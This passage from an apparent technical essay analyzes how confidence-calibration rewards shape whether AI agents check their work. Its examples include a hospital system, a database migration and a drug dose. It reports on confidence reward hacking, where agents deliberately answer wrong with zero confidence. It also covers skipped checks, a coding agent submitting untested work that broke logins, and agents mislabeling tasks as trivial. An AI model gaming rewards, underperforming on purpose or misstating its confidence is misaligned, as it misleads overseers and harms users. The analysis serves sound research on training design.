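The choice of formula therefore determines how heavily training effectively penalizes errors. If training deducts 0.01 for a perfect check, checking increases the average net reward under the outcome reward when more than 1% of the work is wrong. This threshold falls to 0.5% with squared error and 0.11% with the logarithmic penalty. But none of the three formulas penalizes errors more heavily in a hospital's appointment system than on a hobbyist's photo page.

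The formula also affects how much the agent gains by learning which edits are risky. In the earlier example, 0.25% of changes to log messages and 9% of changes to database settings were wrong. An agent that learned to state those two risks instead of 2% for every edit would raise its average reward by 0.024 under the logarithmic penalty but only 0.0012 under squared error. Squared error therefore gives very little incentive to separate small risks from tiny ones, which is what an agent with rare errors most needs to do.

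These figures are averages, and dividing rewards by their spread within a group can still reverse the comparison. In the earlier group of eight rollouts, when all eight succeed, the skippers earn slightly more than the checkers (0.9996 against 0.99), so the checkers' average advantage stays at −0.89 even with the squared-error term.

### Why a developer can't simply raise the price

Giving the confidence term more weight would make checks worth more, but it can also reward deliberate failure. Suppose an agent trained with the logarithmic reward is 60% sure of its answer. It earns −0.07 on average if it gives that answer and states 60% confidence, but 0 if it gives an answer it knows is wrong and states zero confidence.

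In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking. They calculate that it increases the agent's expected reward whenever the agent is less than about 65% sure under the logarithmic reward, or less than 50% sure under a reward that counts squared error double. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with different rewards, without dividing by the spread. The first column below is calculated from their formulas. The others show the model's accuracy on easy and hard questions from HotpotQA, the set that Damani and colleagues used, and on the easier problems from the mathematics set DeepMath.

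| Reward | Value of a perfect check at a 2% error rate | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.020 | 63% | 21% | 53% |
| With squared error | 0.040 | 63% | 20% | 51% |
| With double squared error | 0.059 | 53% | 10% | 0% |
| With logarithmic penalty | 0.118 | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| With logarithmic penalty × 0.19 | 0.038 | 63% | 21% | 53% |
| Hybrid | 0.098 | 61% | 19% | 33% |

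Under the two rewards that allow hacking, accuracy on HotpotQA fell proportionally more on hard questions, as the theory predicts. Some models ended up answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. The same two rewards did much less damage on another mathematics dataset, BigMath, so an incentive to hack doesn't always lead to hacking. Shrinking the logarithmic penalty prevented the problem, but errors were then no longer penalized more heavily.

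The hybrid reward in the last row is more promising. A right answer receives *q* and a wrong one receives *q* + ln(1 − *q*), so confident errors are penalized heavily, but a deliberately wrong answer never scores higher than a right one. Accuracy nearly matched that of correctness-only training on HotpotQA but was much lower on DeepMath, so this reward may be harder to train with.

The hybrid also penalizes overconfidence more than equal underconfidence. This bias seems sensible for risky work, because an agent that slightly overestimates its chance of error will run a few needless checks rather than miss valuable ones.

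### Stating the stakes as a threshold

To make checking depend on risk, the reward has to include the stakes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a simple way to do this for question answering. The instructions state a threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). An agent that is right with probability *p* then gains by answering only if *p* exceeds *t*. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 at 0.9. (At 0.75 it is 3, although the paper gives 2.)

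To choose *t* for a real task, a developer can divide the loss from failure by the sum of that loss and the benefit from success. If a successful database migration is worth $1,000 to the user and a failed one loses $100,000, *t* is about 0.99 and the penalty for a wrong answer is about 99.

Suppose the agent is 98% sure that its migration script is right. If it runs the script untested, it earns 0.98 − 0.02 × 99 = −1 on average, and if it declines, it earns 0. A test that catches 90% of errors, followed by a fix, cuts the chance of failure to 0.2% and raises the average to 0.80. The agent should run the test if the deduction for testing is less than 0.80, and otherwise decline the job or hand it to someone else.

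A weaker test might not help. If it catches only half of the errors, the agent will be 98.99% sure after a pass, still just below the threshold, so it should decline even then.

The threshold determines when the agent should act, but not when it should check. An agent that is 99.9% sure earns 0.90 on average by acting without checking. A perfect check would raise that to 1, so the agent should still check if doing so deducts less than 0.10 from its reward.

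Tan and colleagues show that, apart from a fixed bonus for being right, every confidence reward that never favors deliberate failure is equivalent to averaging Kalai and colleagues' scores over many thresholds. Squared error puts most of its weight on low thresholds and only 0.01% above 0.99. The hybrid weights all thresholds equally, so 1% of its weight is above 0.99. A developer could choose weights to suit the stakes, but a single formula for every task would still apply the same weights to the photo page and the hospital. The threshold has to vary with the task, and the agent has to know what it is.

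Kalai and colleagues designed the thresholds for testing models, not for training agents. They reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, which rewards guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) recommends tests that state the penalty for errors, to see whether a model declines to answer more often when the penalty is higher. A similar test could measure whether an agent checks more often as the penalty rises. The result isn't obvious, since the file-reading agent in *Calibrate-Then-Act* tested first whatever the penalties were.

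### Weighting losses by severity

A developer can also weight each failure by the harm it would do, but applying the weight in the wrong place rewards the agent for misstating its confidence. Suppose the developer multiplies squared error by 100 only when the work is wrong. An agent that is 98% sure then gets the best average score by stating 33%. The scoring rule is no longer proper, and a user who relied on the stated figure would be badly misled.

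The simplest fix is to leave the confidence term alone and deduct points for harm separately. If a wrong edit loses an extra 99 points whatever confidence the agent states, the agent still scores best by stating 98%, and a perfect check raises its expected score by about 2 points instead of 0.04. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, separates right and wrong answers in a similar way, giving every right answer at least 1 point and every wrong answer at most 0, whatever the stated confidence. That minimum gap is the same for every task, but a developer could make it larger for riskier tasks.

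Very large penalties can make training unstable, because one failure may outweigh thousands of ordinary results. The developer can avoid this by keeping the penalty for a failure at one point and setting the deduction for a check to the real cost of the check divided by the real harm of a failure. The three earlier examples follow, with checks that catch 90% of errors.

| Task | Gain from checking | Usual deduction | Deduction scaled to stakes | Best choice after scaling |
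|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a typo; $0.50 check, $1 of harm | 0.009 | 0.01 | 0.5 | Skip |
| Migrate a database; $20 check, $100,000 of harm | 0.009 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | Check |
| Give a drug dose; $1 check, $1,000,000 of harm | 0.0018 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | Check |

Scaling makes the average reward favor the right choice in all three cases, but the agent may still not learn to make that choice if failures are rare or if rewards are divided by their spread.

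Someone also has to supply the weights. Kalai and colleagues call a penalty that matches real harm "impractical" because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. This is a serious objection to precise weights but a weaker one to rough weights. In the earlier calculation with independent tests, the stakes had to rise nearly tenfold to justify one more test, so an estimate of harm that is wrong by a factor of three will often still lead to the right number of tests. Sorting tasks into a few classes, such as reversible, costly and life-threatening, might be enough. The task's author should choose the class before training, because an agent that classified its own tasks could raise its reward by calling them trivial.

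### Training for the worst cases

Some objectives give bad outcomes more weight than a plain average would. One is conditional value at risk, the average loss over the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. Using it can lead to far too much checking, even though it might seem well suited to rare disasters.

The usual test uses 1 unit and catches 90% of errors, and 2% of edits are wrong. If the agent never tests, every edit in the worst 1% loses the full stakes, *S*. If it always tests, 0.2% of edits fail, so the average loss over the worst 1% is 0.2 × *S* + 1, including the unit used by the test. By this measure, testing is worthwhile whenever the stakes exceed 1.25 units, compared with 56 under the one-check rule. An agent trained this way would test nearly every edit to the photo page.

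The measure also needs realistic losses. A pass-or-fail grader assigns the same loss to a typo and a lost database, so the worst 1% contains both in whatever proportion they occur. If the losses reflect real harm and the developer measures them across all tasks together, database failures dominate, but mostly because of the severity weights. Training on the worst 1% also makes learning noisier, since a batch of 512 rollouts contains only about five such cases.

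A stronger reason to focus on the worst cases is that losses can grow faster than the number of failures, as when one error affects a thousand services at once. A developer who can estimate that extra harm should include it in the losses and keep using the average. Conditional value at risk is more useful when nobody can estimate the harm but everyone agrees that large failures are unacceptable.

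### Confidence on long tasks

An agent on a long task has to judge whether the whole attempt will succeed, often before it has much evidence. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to state its probability of success at every step, using the squared error between that probability and the final result. The main tests used ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks that the agent completes by typing commands.

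The gap between confidence and success fell from 42 percentage points to between 5 and 12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of this drop came from agents learning that failure was common. Their average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Only 6% of steps belonged to attempts that succeeded, so an agent that always reported 6% confidence would have had almost no gap.

The agent's judgment did improve somewhat. Among the 10% of early steps where it was most confident, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. But it had learned which tasks it would probably fail, not which attempts at the same task were going wrong. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, it did get better at recognizing failing attempts in the first few steps, but this gain disappeared when Hathidara measured it over whole episodes. Each version came from a single training run.

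Knowing which tasks are risky is still enough to direct checks to database settings instead of log messages. Hathidara suggests that agents could use their confidence to decide whether to continue, gather more evidence or ask a person. But the main experiments measured confidence and success, not whether the agent checked more when it had doubts.

### Forecasting the result of a check

*ANTE* comes closer to linking confidence with checks. Before each action, its coding agent predicts whether any check it is about to run will pass and whether the command will finish without an error. It also labels the forecast "trust" or "abstain". When the agent abstains, it still takes the action but doesn't stand by its forecast.

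On software repair tasks, training scores this label only when the agent runs a check that gives a clear result. A correct trusted forecast normally earns 0.05, a wrong one loses 0.0625, and abstaining loses 0.02. Trusting has a positive expected score when the forecast has more than about a 56% chance of being right, but because abstaining also loses reward, trusting is the better choice above about 38%. This 38% cutoff is a version of Kalai and colleagues' threshold, but it is far below the 99% that the database migration requires, and it doesn't vary with the stakes.

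With a 32-billion-parameter model, the method raised the share of correct forecasts from 44% to 69% during training. The agent fixed 57.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, compared with 51.0% for a similar agent trained without forecasts. A version that made forecasts but got no reward for its trust decisions fixed 54.2%, so about half of the gain came from forecasting alone.

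The agent can also use its uncertainty to choose better actions. In one variant, whenever it abstains or predicts failure, it drafts three alternatives and carries out the one with the best forecast. This added 2.4 percentage points for a 14-billion-parameter model but only 0.6 for the largest model. The agent sensibly spends more effort where it is unsure, but it doesn't consider how much harm an error would do.

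The scoring may even favor less informative checks. An agent that already knows a test will pass can earn 0.05 by running it, while a test with a 50% chance of passing earns −0.006 at best, even though it is usually far more informative. *ANTE* compares each score with the average for similar forecasts on the same task. This should stop the agent from earning much by running more tests, but it still favors tests with predictable results.

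The share of steps with a scored forecast held steady during training, so the agent showed no sign of abandoning checks or padding its work with easy ones. But a skipped check gets no score. *ANTE* describes a coding agent, trained without forecasts, that couldn't get a project's authentication tests to run and submitted its work anyway, breaking logins for some users. A forecast would have exposed the problem only if the agent had managed to run those tests.

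### Well calibrated but still careless

An agent can be honest about its uncertainty and still not check its work. Suppose 2% of its edits are wrong and training deducts 0.05 for a perfect check. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, the check raises the expected reward by only about 0.04, so the best policy is to skip it and report 98% confidence. The agent is then perfectly calibrated, but 2% of the edits it deploys to the hospital's system are wrong.

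An honest confidence estimate is still useful if the agent reports it before anyone relies on the work. The hospital could see the 98% and run the test itself, while the hobbyist could accept the edit. The developer doesn't have to guess the stakes, because the people who know them decide whether to check. This works poorly for agents that act without supervision, though, because reporting doubt doesn't help if the agent has already deleted the database.

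Checking in proportion to risk also requires very accurate estimates of small probabilities. With stakes of 1,000, the usual test is worth 18 units if 2% of edits are wrong, but only 0.9 if 0.1% are, which is too little to justify running it. A user who sees "98%" therefore needs to know that the true figure isn't 99.9%. Those figures differ by 1.9 percentage points, while the best result from Damani and colleagues was an average gap of 3 points between confidence and accuracy. Their questions and Hathidara's tasks also had high failure rates, so they are weak evidence about agents that seldom fail.

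Calibration also can't be better than the grader. Tan and colleagues warn that grading errors may affect the model's confidence. In the earlier example, where the grader misses the half of bad edits that corrupt invoices, an agent with a 2% error rate will learn to report 99% confidence. That is perfectly calibrated to the grader's verdicts, but only 98% of the agent's edits are correct.
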